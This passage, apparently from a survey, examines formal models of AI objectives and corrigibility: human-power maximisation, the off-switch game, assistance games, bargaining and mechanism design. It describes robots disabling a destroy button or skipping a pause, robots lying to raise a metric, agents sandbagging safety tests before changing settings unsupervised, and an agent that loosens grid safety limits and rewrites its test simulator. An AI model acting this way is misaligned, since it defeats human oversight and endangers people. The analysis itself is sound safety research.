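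In the second model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers in a row it will require, and starts again if they don't match. With γₕ = 0.99, the person's capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation, which makes two rounds including the order. It asks more patient people for more confirmations. The 2025 version recommended three rounds for the same numbers because it didn't discount the first attempt.

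The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better if they know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two buttons and two tasks. Suppose the robot secretly decides which button will trigger which task. The person can only guess, and attains either goal with probability ½, so with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and does task A, one goal is certain and their power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, a fully rational person can attain either goal and has 1 bit. The 2026 paper proves more generally that, with one perfectly rational person, a robot that fully maximises L never loses by committing itself to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains.

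Another example from 2025 is less reassuring, because the robot can raise P by lying. Alice and Bob each have one goal, and each must cooperate or defect. If both defect, each attains their goal with probability 1/6. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the cooperator with probability 1/3. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. Each therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. With correct beliefs, one of them ends up with a capability of 1 and the other with 1/3. But if the robot makes each believe that the other will defect, both will cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.3 to −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what it predicts they will do.

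### The pause button and the destroy button

In the last toy model, the robot's help raises a person's power from x bits to y bits. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button adds one bit to the person's power by giving them one more choice. The robot expects to be paused at the next step with probability p and destroyed with probability q. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. With y = 100, x = 90 and γᵣ = 0.99, it enables the pause button if p is below about 1/11.

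The calculation mixes up its units, though. It describes x and y as bits but then uses them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 version did. The difference between 100 goals and 90 goals is only 0.15 bits. If we apply the formulas for P and L to powers in bits, and write d for y − x, the robot enables the pause button if

γᵣ · p · (2^(ξηd) − 1) < 2^(ξη) − 1

This is a much stricter condition. The table shows the limits for ξ = η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.99. For the destroy button, it assumes that the robot expects no pauses.

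| Robot's help (d) | Enables the pause button if p is below | Enables the destroy button if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.03% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

So a slightly useful robot always permits pauses, while one that multiplies the number of goals people can attain by a thousand hardly ever does. The prediction that the robot will usually allow a pause doesn't hold for the systems people would rely on most.

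Whether disabling the destroy button is a flaw depends on why people would press it. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by the robot's own measure, so the behaviour isn't clearly undesirable. If someone might hit the button by accident and lose valuable help forever, a designer may well want some protection. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham found that the robot is similarly cautious about providing a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person can attain 100 goals while awake, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that they take it is below about one in a million per step.

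But people would usually want to destroy a robot because they had discovered that it was doing harm. In the model, q is a fixed number, so a button press gives the robot no evidence about whether it is doing harm. A robot that overestimates how much it helps will be especially sure that the button should be disabled, yet people may need to destroy such a robot. The model also assumes that nobody can build a replacement. If people could, destruction would be more like a pause. Disabling the button therefore seems to be a flaw in any robot whose world model might be wrong.

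Heitzig and Potham describe a possible remedy in which the designer makes the robot assume that, at each step, it has a small chance of becoming corrupted and starting to minimise human power. A working destroy button would then protect people if the robot became corrupted, which should give the robot a reason to leave the button enabled. They don't apply this remedy to the button model, and the result would depend on the corruption rate the designer chose.

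### Comparison with channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a different measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states, which is the most information the actions could transmit to those states. If someone can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, both empowerment and individual power are log₂ k bits. If two buttons each produce the intended outcome 90% of the time and the other outcome otherwise, empowerment is 0.53 bits, while individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power with ζ = 1 is never below empowerment when a fully rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a goal.

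When people make mistakes, increasing one measure can reduce the other. A menu of 20 options has a capacity of 4.3 bits however often people choose wrongly, so a robot that maximised capacity would keep adding options and have no reason to ask for confirmation.

Channel capacity also does not depend on whether anyone could want the outcomes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could respond to a person over three steps. Under the first, the person can flip any one of seven useless switches or do nothing at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits, but can attain none of their four goals. Under the second, the person can attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that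 maximises channel capacity therefore chooses the first response.

The second example has two goals and two buttons that each work 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, a person who still trusts the labels never reaches the goal they intend. Measures based only on information don't change, because the outcomes depend on the buttons as strongly as before. Individual power drops sharply, provided the robot's model of the person correctly predicts that they will keep trusting the labels.

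The measures can still partly agree despite such failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by capacity and by a score based on individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58. This setting favoured agreement, since every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were swapped. The researchers don't claim either measure is a safe objective on its own.

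An assistant that maximises only one person's empowerment can also harm others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise one user's influence on later states in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. They measured influence by the information that the user's actual behaviour transmits, which may be less than the channel capacity. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistants reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the setting. Heitzig and Potham's P counts such a loss if the sum includes the bystander, but their axioms don't determine whom to include.

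### What the objective depends on

One claim of independence holds up, because the robot's objective doesn't change if it finds out that Alice wants tea. The objective therefore avoids the problem that many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Alice can still get her tea, because the objective gives the robot a reason to make itself respond to her orders.

The objective depends heavily on the list of possible goals. Suppose the robot can buy either a kettle or a coffee machine, and the list contains "tea", "espresso", "latte", "cappuccino" and "mocha". The kettle makes one goal attainable, which gives 0 bits, and the coffee machine makes four attainable, which gives 2 bits. If the list had a single goal "coffee" instead of the four coffee drinks, the two would tie. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest making every single state a goal. The result then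 depends on how finely the world model divides the states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could also game the choice of its own goal list.

The model of human behaviour affects the objective just as much. The robot gives shorter menus to people it considers error-prone, and it takes the destroy button away from people it expects to press it. The model must also cover what people know, since Alice can't use an unlocked door that she believes is locked. This gives the robot a reason to tell her that the door is unlocked, but it also makes people's information part of the objective.

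The world model is part of the objective too. Bowling and colleagues' goals rank histories without reference to the environment, but power depends on what people could have done. Suppose Alice reads in the living room all evening and nobody tries the garden door. Everyone observes and does the same things whether the door is locked or unlocked, but Alice has more power if it is unlocked. If the robot later learns that the door was locked, it must lower its assessment of that evening. For a robot whose objective is a clean room, learning about the door could change its plans but not its assessment of what happened.

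Finally, a person's power depends on the robot's policy. If Alice can't lift a heavy box, whether she can get it moved depends on whether the robot would help. The value of a state can therefore change when the robot learns to behave differently. In a world model where no state ever recurs, the robot can resolve this circularity by working backwards from the final states. There may be no single answer if states can recur. In a two-state example from 2025, Heitzig and Potham found that the equations for one person's behaviour can have three solutions, depending on how rational the person is.

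Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise with assistance games, in which the robot does form beliefs about what people want. The robot would weight each possible goal by its current probability instead of counting all goals equally. The length of the list would then matter less, because four kinds of coffee that Alice never drinks would get little weight. But the objective would change whenever the robot learned something about her goals.

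## How axioms on objectives differ from game-theoretic solution concepts

The axioms in the earlier sections determine the form of an objective from a preference relation. A solution concept in game theory takes objectives as given, as part of a full description of a game that also specifies the players, the actions open to them and the information structure. It returns a combination of strategies, one for each player, or a set of such combinations. The best-known example is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

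Whether a robot will let someone switch it off is a question for game-theoretic solution concepts. Knowing that the robot's ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity doesn't answer it, and neither does knowing its exact utility function.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action on behalf of a human. The robot can act at once, which leaves the human no chance to stop it; switch itself off; or defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

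Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 with equal probability, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) = 1. A human who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so deferring is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free information.

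If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

½(1 − e) × 10 + ½e × (−8) = 5 − 9e

Deferring has a higher expected payoff than acting, which gets 1, only if the probability of a mistake, e, is below 4/9. A robot that expects one mistake in ten gets 4.1 from deferring, so it waits. A robot with the same objective that expects a mistake half the time would get 0.5 from deferring, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

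Whether the robot should defer depends on its own confidence as well as the human's reliability. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, deferring beats acting only if the human's error rate e is below 4(1 − p)/(4 + p). For p = 0.9 the limit is about 8%, and for p = 1 it is zero, so a robot that is certain what the human wants will override anyone who might make a mistake.

The solution concept affects this calculation through e. If we treat the human as a player who responds as well as possible to each situation, e is 0. If we treat the human as part of the environment, like a storm that cuts the power with a fixed probability whatever the action is worth, the robot can't learn anything by waiting. If the power stays on with probability q, deferring is worth q × 1, which is never more than acting is worth.

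Researchers disagree about how to model the cases in between. The original paper models people as making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that someone who errs at random isn't a player in the usual sense. They substitute a perfectly rational player who has the human's utility function with some probability and its exact opposite otherwise. With an error rate of e, this also gives 5 − 9e, although the last term of their main theorem is printed with the wrong probability and only the proof has the right one.

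Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it odd to describe a fallible person as someone who minimises their own utility. They also object that Wängberg's robot never learns what the human likes. In their version, the human first compares some options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates the human's utility from the answers before it decides. They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each strategy is best given the player's beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The main result still holds in this version, so the robot has no reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes unless it is uncertain about the human's utility.

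### The same payoffs with different information

Changing who knows what can also change the robot's behaviour while the payoffs stay fixed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the robot has code that suits only one of them. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

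| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Only the human knows the version, and only the robot knows the type of code. If the robot always asks, the human can do no better than refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over both versions is then 1. The pair does best, with an average payoff of 1.75, when the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the human answers as before. The robot therefore bypasses the human on legacy code, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

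If the human can see the type of code too, the robot should always ask, and this plan is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If neither of them can see it, the robot should still always ask, but the plan is worth 1.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything the robot knows, some best plan has the robot always defer, and if the robot knows everything the human knows, some best plan has it never defer. Between these extremes, they found games in which giving the human more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. Extra information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, so a designer who wants deference for its own sake can't treat a high payoff as a sign of it.

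### What assistance games assume

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines assistance games in general as games between a human and a robot with identical rewards. The reward at each step depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players know the rules and start with the same probabilities for θ. Both see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ.

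A human in such a game may do best by teaching the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.46 to the human and a staple 0.54, while the robot knows only that the two values add up to 1. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.08. The robot would learn from this only that staples are worth more, and would make 90 of them, worth 48.6. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.08 less than two staples, the robot can infer that the values are close and make 50 of each, worth 1.4 more than 90 staples.

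This works only if the robot interprets the human's behavior correctly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches. A literal human acts as if alone, and a literal robot assumes that the human does so. A pedagogic human teaches a literal robot as well as possible, and a pedagogic robot assumes that it is being taught. In every game with shared payoffs, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. If both start out literal, making the robot pedagogic can't improve the result, because a literal robot is already the best partner for a literal human, and making the human pedagogic can't make the result worse. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human will use the robot therefore has some reason to build a literal one.

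Even two perfectly rational players with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Suppose a human wants tea or coffee with equal probability and can tell a robot which only by holding up a red or green card. The right drink is worth 1 to both players and the wrong one 0. Both players do best if they use red for tea and green for coffee, or if they both use the reverse. If the human follows one convention and the robot the other, every drink is wrong. There is also an equilibrium in which the human picks cards at random and the robot always makes tea. The drink is then right half the time, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

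The shared objective ranks both conventions equally, so something outside it, such as a common language or a label on the card, has to determine which one is used. The best pair of policies gives the result the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, and they leave the choice among several best pairs to later work.

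In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the two players can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. Even finding a best pair of policies is hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, which most experts doubt.

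They also provide efficient algorithms that reach this share. Over T rounds, the total shortfall below 63% of the best reward grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only about as fast as the square root of T. The guarantee's weakness is that it holds only if the human follows an algorithm too, which an ordinary user won't do.

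### Predicting people instead of looking for an equilibrium

Heitzig and Potham model people without using an equilibrium, so they don't have to choose one. The robot that maximises human power relies on the designer's model of people, which can include how they adapt to what the robot has already done. It doesn't assume that people respond as well as possible to its policy, because people can't observe a policy. In the 2025 version, the robot works out people's behaviour first and its own policy afterwards, partly to avoid multiple equilibria.

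In the card example, a model in which people hold up red for tea implies that the robot should make tea when the card is red. If the model is wrong, the robot makes the wrong drink every time. The approach therefore requires predicting how people will behave instead of choosing among solutions. This is probably an improvement when there is plenty of data on how people behave, but a step backward when a new kind of robot leads them to behave in new ways.

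The choice also changes why a robot would leave an off switch alone. The people in Heitzig and Potham's button model act like the storm in the off-switch game, so the robot learns nothing from a press and keeps the pause button only for the power it gives people. But Heitzig and Potham don't need to assume, as they say assistance games do, that each person has a true utility function the robot can identify.

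### Axioms for bargains

Solution concepts can have axioms of their own, which makes them easy to confuse with axioms on objectives. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can reach any of a range of agreements, and who get a fixed fallback if they don't agree. Each already has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Nash's axioms concern the rule that picks an agreement:

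- *Efficiency*: no other available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- *Invariance*: changing the unit or zero point of a person's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some agreements that the rule didn't pick become unavailable, it still picks the same one.

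Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two people's gains in utility over the fallback.

To prove this, we use invariance to choose units so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the agreement with the highest product is (1, 1). No available agreement can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) in a lottery would give a product above 1. So the available agreements all lie in the triangle of non-negative utilities that add up to at most 2. If the whole triangle were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the points that aren't available doesn't change this choice.

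Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $100 but get nothing if they disagree. Alice's utility is the amount she receives, and Bob's is the square root of the amount he receives, which means he dislikes risk. If Alice gets x dollars, the product of their utilities is x√(100 − x), which is highest when x is about 66.67. Bob therefore gets only a third of the money because he dislikes risk.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the fourth axiom with one about how a person's share responds when their prospects improve, and again found a unique solution. It gives each person the same fraction of their maximum utility. Alice then gets $61.80, which is 61.8% of her maximum, and Bob's utility of √38.20 is 61.8% of his maximum of 10. The two calculations use the same objectives for Alice and Bob but place different conditions on the agreement.

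In 1953 Nash proposed to support such axioms by a second route, now called the Nash programme, which models the negotiation itself as a game and checks whether its equilibrium gives the same result. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, the two people take turns making offers, and each rejection multiplies the value of any later agreement by a discount δ for both. In equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough for the other to accept. Let x be Alice's share when she proposes and y her share when Bob does. Then y = δx and √(100 − x) = δ√(100 − y), which gives

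x = 100(1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³)

With δ = 0.9, Alice gets $70.11 if she makes the first offer and $63.10 if Bob does. With δ = 0.99, the amounts are $67.00 and $66.33. As δ approaches 1, so that delay reduces the payoffs less, both amounts approach the $66.67 that follows from Nash's axioms.

The game can show how much it helps to go first, which the axioms leave out, and how much it helps to be patient. According to the formula in the lecture notes for MIT's *6.972* (2005), if two people care only about money and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient one gets 71% of the money by proposing first, while the less patient one gets 36% by proposing first. But Vartiainen's *Mechanism Design view to the Nash Program* points out that the predictions may be highly sensitive to such details, which an analyst often doesn't know.

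### Axioms for Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium has an axiomatic characterisation too. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, define a solution concept as a function that assigns to every finite game a set of strategy combinations, in which players may randomise. They require it to assign at least one combination to each game and to satisfy three axioms:

- *Consequentialism*: if two of a player's actions always have the same consequences for everyone, the player may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
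- *Consistency*: if players use the same strategies in two games, they also use them when a coin toss decides which game it is and they have to choose before the toss.
- *Rationality*: if one action is better for a player than every other action, whatever the others do, the player uses it with some positive probability.

For example, if drivers keep left in fog and keep left in sunshine, consistency requires that they also be allowed to keep left when they don't know the weather. Brandl and Brandt prove that the only solution concept satisfying the axioms is the one that returns every Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if a solution concept comes close enough to satisfying the axioms and doesn't depend on the names of actions, it returns only approximate Nash equilibria.

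Consistency and the independence axiom both involve a coin toss, but independence restricts how one agent ranks lotteries, while consistency restricts what players do across different games, whose payoffs are already given as numbers. The rationality axiom doesn't refer to expected payoffs, yet the three axioms together imply that each player maximises them.

| Axioms | What they take as given | What they constrain |
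|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries over outcomes | An agent's ranking of the lotteries |
| Nash | Two utility functions, the available agreements and a fallback | The agreement |
| Brandl and Brandt | Every player's actions and payoffs | The strategies that players use |

The theorem doesn't help a robot choose between conventions. Under consequentialism the names of actions can't matter, and swapping the names of the two cards turns "red for tea" into "green for tea", so any rule that allows one convention must allow the other. The theorem also implies that any rule that always narrows down the set of equilibria violates at least one axiom in some game. This is less of a problem for assistance games because, among games with shared payoffs, the rule "use a best pair of strategies" satisfies all three axioms. A designer can therefore exclude the equilibrium in which the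 robot ignores the cards.

Uniqueness also depends on how players randomise. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light is the standard example. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) shows that when players can correlate their actions this way, Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and a still looser concept all satisfy the corresponding axioms.

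AI agents may call for further solution concepts. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that such agents might be able to read each other's source code before they act. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. In the ordinary game, both defect. But if each player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. Submitting programs changes only what the players can observe and commit to, not the payoffs for each pair of actions.

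### When nobody knows what the AI prefers

Assistance games assume that the robot already has the right objective, which is to maximize the human's reward, and only has to learn what that reward is. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead assumes that the designer doesn't know the AI's preferences, what it can do or what it knows, and has to give it incentives to behave well anyway. Economists call this mechanism design and have long used it for auctions, where the seller doesn't know what the bidders would pay.

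In the model, AI's *type* consists of the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the state of the world and the quality of the information it will receive. The designer commits to a mechanism in advance, and then:

1. The AI, which knows its own type, sends a report.
2. The mechanism replies, for instance with a recommended plan.
3. The AI privately receives some information about the world and acts.
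4. The AI gets its own payoff from the action plus a reward that the mechanism sets. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban.

A report can be anything the designer observes before deciding how to treat the AI, such as its scores on a safety evaluation. An AI can lie through such scores only by understating its capability, since it can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond it.

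The designer has to prevent lying, disobedience and the combination of the two. Suppose a developer closely supervises any coding agent that tests as strong and leaves the others alone. A strong agent gets a payoff of 2 if it shows its strength and obeys, 0 if it shows its strength and disobeys, and 1 if it hides its strength and obeys. It does worse by only lying or only disobeying than by doing neither, but it gets 5 if it does both, by hiding its strength and then rewriting the server's settings unsupervised. The developer can prevent this by banning agents that test as weak from changing the settings. The ban doesn't affect agents that really are weak, since they couldn't make such changes anyway, but the developer must be able to enforce it.

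Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* that narrows the designer's search through infinitely many possible mechanisms. A direct mechanism can produce any outcome that some mechanism can produce in equilibrium. In a direct mechanism, the AI reports its type, receives a recommendation that this type can carry out, and finds it best to be honest and obedient. To build one, the designer asks for the type, works out which message that type would have sent in the original mechanism, and recommends what the type would then have done. Lying to the new mechanism amounts to sending another type's message in the old one, which gained the AI nothing. This last step assumes that an AI able to pass for another type can also send every message open to that type.

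The principle doesn't guarantee that the direct mechanism is simple, fast or even computable, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out about the classical version. Bergemann and colleagues also require only that honesty and obedience be one equilibrium. There may be others, so the problem of selecting among them remains.

The revelation principle also depends on the form of the agents' objectives, which the axioms constrain. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) shows that the classical principle can fail for players who follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities and so violate independence. Bergemann and colleagues give their AI an expected-utility objective from the start. They suggest reading its "preferences" as shorthand for coherent behaviour, but this reading depends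 on AI systems behaving coherently, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### Using both

A solution concept can be applied to any payoffs the designer enters, including ones that reward a robot for breaking vases. Axioms on objectives give the payoffs a meaning. If switching off is worth 0, payoffs of +10 for a good action and −8 for a bad one mean that the owner would accept the action if its chance of being good were at least 4/9. A more cautious owner might require a chance of 80%, which corresponds to +10 and −40. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, acting is worth −15 to this second owner and deferring is worth 5 − 25e, where e is the owner's error rate. With an error rate of 30%, the first owner's robot defers, which is worth 2.3 to that owner, while the second owner's robot switches itself off, because deferring would be worth −2.5. The rules and the error rate are the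 same in both cases, so the robots choose differently only because their objectives differ.

Axioms can also require behavior that no equilibrium would produce, and a designer can then use the game to calculate how much the requirement lowers the payoff. The shutdown desiderata D1 and D2 in an earlier section make an agent follow the instruction it gets, however often the human is wrong. Suppose a designer also forbids the first owner's robot to act without asking. The rule changes nothing while the human errs less than 4/9 of the time, since the robot would ask anyway. At an error rate of one half, the robot gets 0.5 instead of 1. At higher error rates the loss rises to at most 1, because the robot can still switch itself off. A designer who suspects that the robot's estimate of e is wrong may think this loss is worth accepting, but can't calculate it from the axioms alone.

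## What an agent that satisfies the axioms may still do

An agent can satisfy every axiom on objectives and still be unsafe. The axioms may rule out almost none of its possible actions, its objective may be wrong, or training may have produced a system with no stable objective.

### Every policy is optimal for some objective

Any policy that never randomises, however silly, is optimal for the utility function that gives a history 1 if all its actions are ones the policy would pick, and 0 otherwise. The policy is certain to get 1 in every environment, and no policy can get more.

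A robot that throws every plate it sees at the wall therefore maximises expected utility, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem its preferences satisfy all four axioms. With the scores above, any policy that has some chance of sparing a plate does strictly worse. Giving every history utility 0 would make the proof shorter, but then all policies would tie. Adding the fifth axiom hardly restricts behaviour further, since, as we saw earlier, any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward.

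The same trick explains away apparent violations of the axioms. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a second penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent's preferences look cyclic, but they need not be if a banana now and a banana later are different outcomes. The agent may prefer a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. When outcomes are whole histories, an agent never faces the same option twice, so its choices over its lifetime can't form a cycle.

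The axioms exclude much more when outcomes are described coarsely. Suppose only the final state of the kitchen counts, and a tester offers the robot a choice between every pair of states. With three states there are eight possible patterns of strict choices, and six of them are transitive. With ten states there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which about 3.6 million, or one in ten million, are transitive. Limiting what a reward may depend on has a similar effect. Even so, the plate-throwing robot can satisfy the axioms, because it may prefer broken plates.

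To predict anything from the axioms, we therefore need to know something about the agent's utility function. Bales suggests that future systems may be similar enough to present ones for research on current training methods to apply, or that they may tend to have simple utility functions because these are easier to compute. The 1-or-0 function above isn't simple in this sense, because it is as complicated as the policy it describes. We also need to limit which beliefs we can attribute to the robot, because otherwise we could still explain anything it does.

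This reply works, but the predictions then depend mostly on the added assumptions. For example, an agent that wants to win as many chess games as possible has a reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because its goal has no limits on place, time or amount. An agent that wants to win one game this afternoon satisfies the same axioms but has much less reason to do either.

The triviality argument is less of a problem for a designer, who chooses the outcomes and their utilities before the robot acts. It shows that one can't infer much about an unknown agent from the axioms, but a designer can still use them to write an objective.

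### A capable agent with a wrong objective

The designer may still get the objective wrong, for instance by treating a means as an end. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

In their model, a true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down exactly, so the agent gets a proxy, r̂. Both functions are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. After the designer fixes the proxy, the agent learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms.

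The paper measures its performance against two reference points:

- *Contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network is an example. It will probably fall over and stay there.
- *Primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

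The interesting case is the one in which V₀ is well above V̄. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the uninformed function. The main theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. If the designer describes r* in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least this many bits. To find p, take each outcome, ask with what probability an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, and average over the possible environments. The highest such average for any outcome is p. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins:

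D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that what the agent can attain gives no information about r*.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0, and only one in a thousand is safe. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million lists, and the agent can attain only the outcomes on one of them. The designer doesn't know which list it will be, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward. For the agent to pick a safe outcome half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first on half the lists. This takes D(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or about 4 bits, per list, so about 4 million bits in total.

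An agent that acts at random can be much safer in the same world. In the example, 90% of policies could lead to a safe outcome even though only one attainable outcome in a thousand is safe. A robot can lie on the floor in countless ways, for instance, and they all leave the world much as it was. Only an agent that understands its environment can find the few policies that lead to strange outcomes.

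Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Now suppose it is extremely capable, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on how the code performs in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so the code still passes. This reduces the number of outages but creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who knew about these two tricks could rule them out, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

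Optimising the proxy less can help. In another theorem, the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and picks each with probability proportional to e^(λx), where x is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure. If one policy's expected proxy reward is one unit higher than another's, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to pick it when λ = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when λ = 10. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some λ together give more than V₀, as long as the starting policies sometimes differ in their results. They compare this to keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that a good λ exists, and a designer who sets λ too high gets no warning.

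### Which assumptions carry the result

Random behaviour is safe by definition. The threshold is never above V₀, so the best uninformed policy can't count as catastrophic. In a chemical plant where the robot stands next to the valves, random behaviour might be deadly. V₀ would then be low, and there might be no room for a threshold between V₀ and primordial value.

The theorem depends most on the assumption that rewards are independent, because under that assumption the designer can't teach the agent anything general. If the designer tells the agent that one history with a broken vase is bad, the agent learns nothing about other histories with broken vases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group share a reward. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the easiest group to reach.

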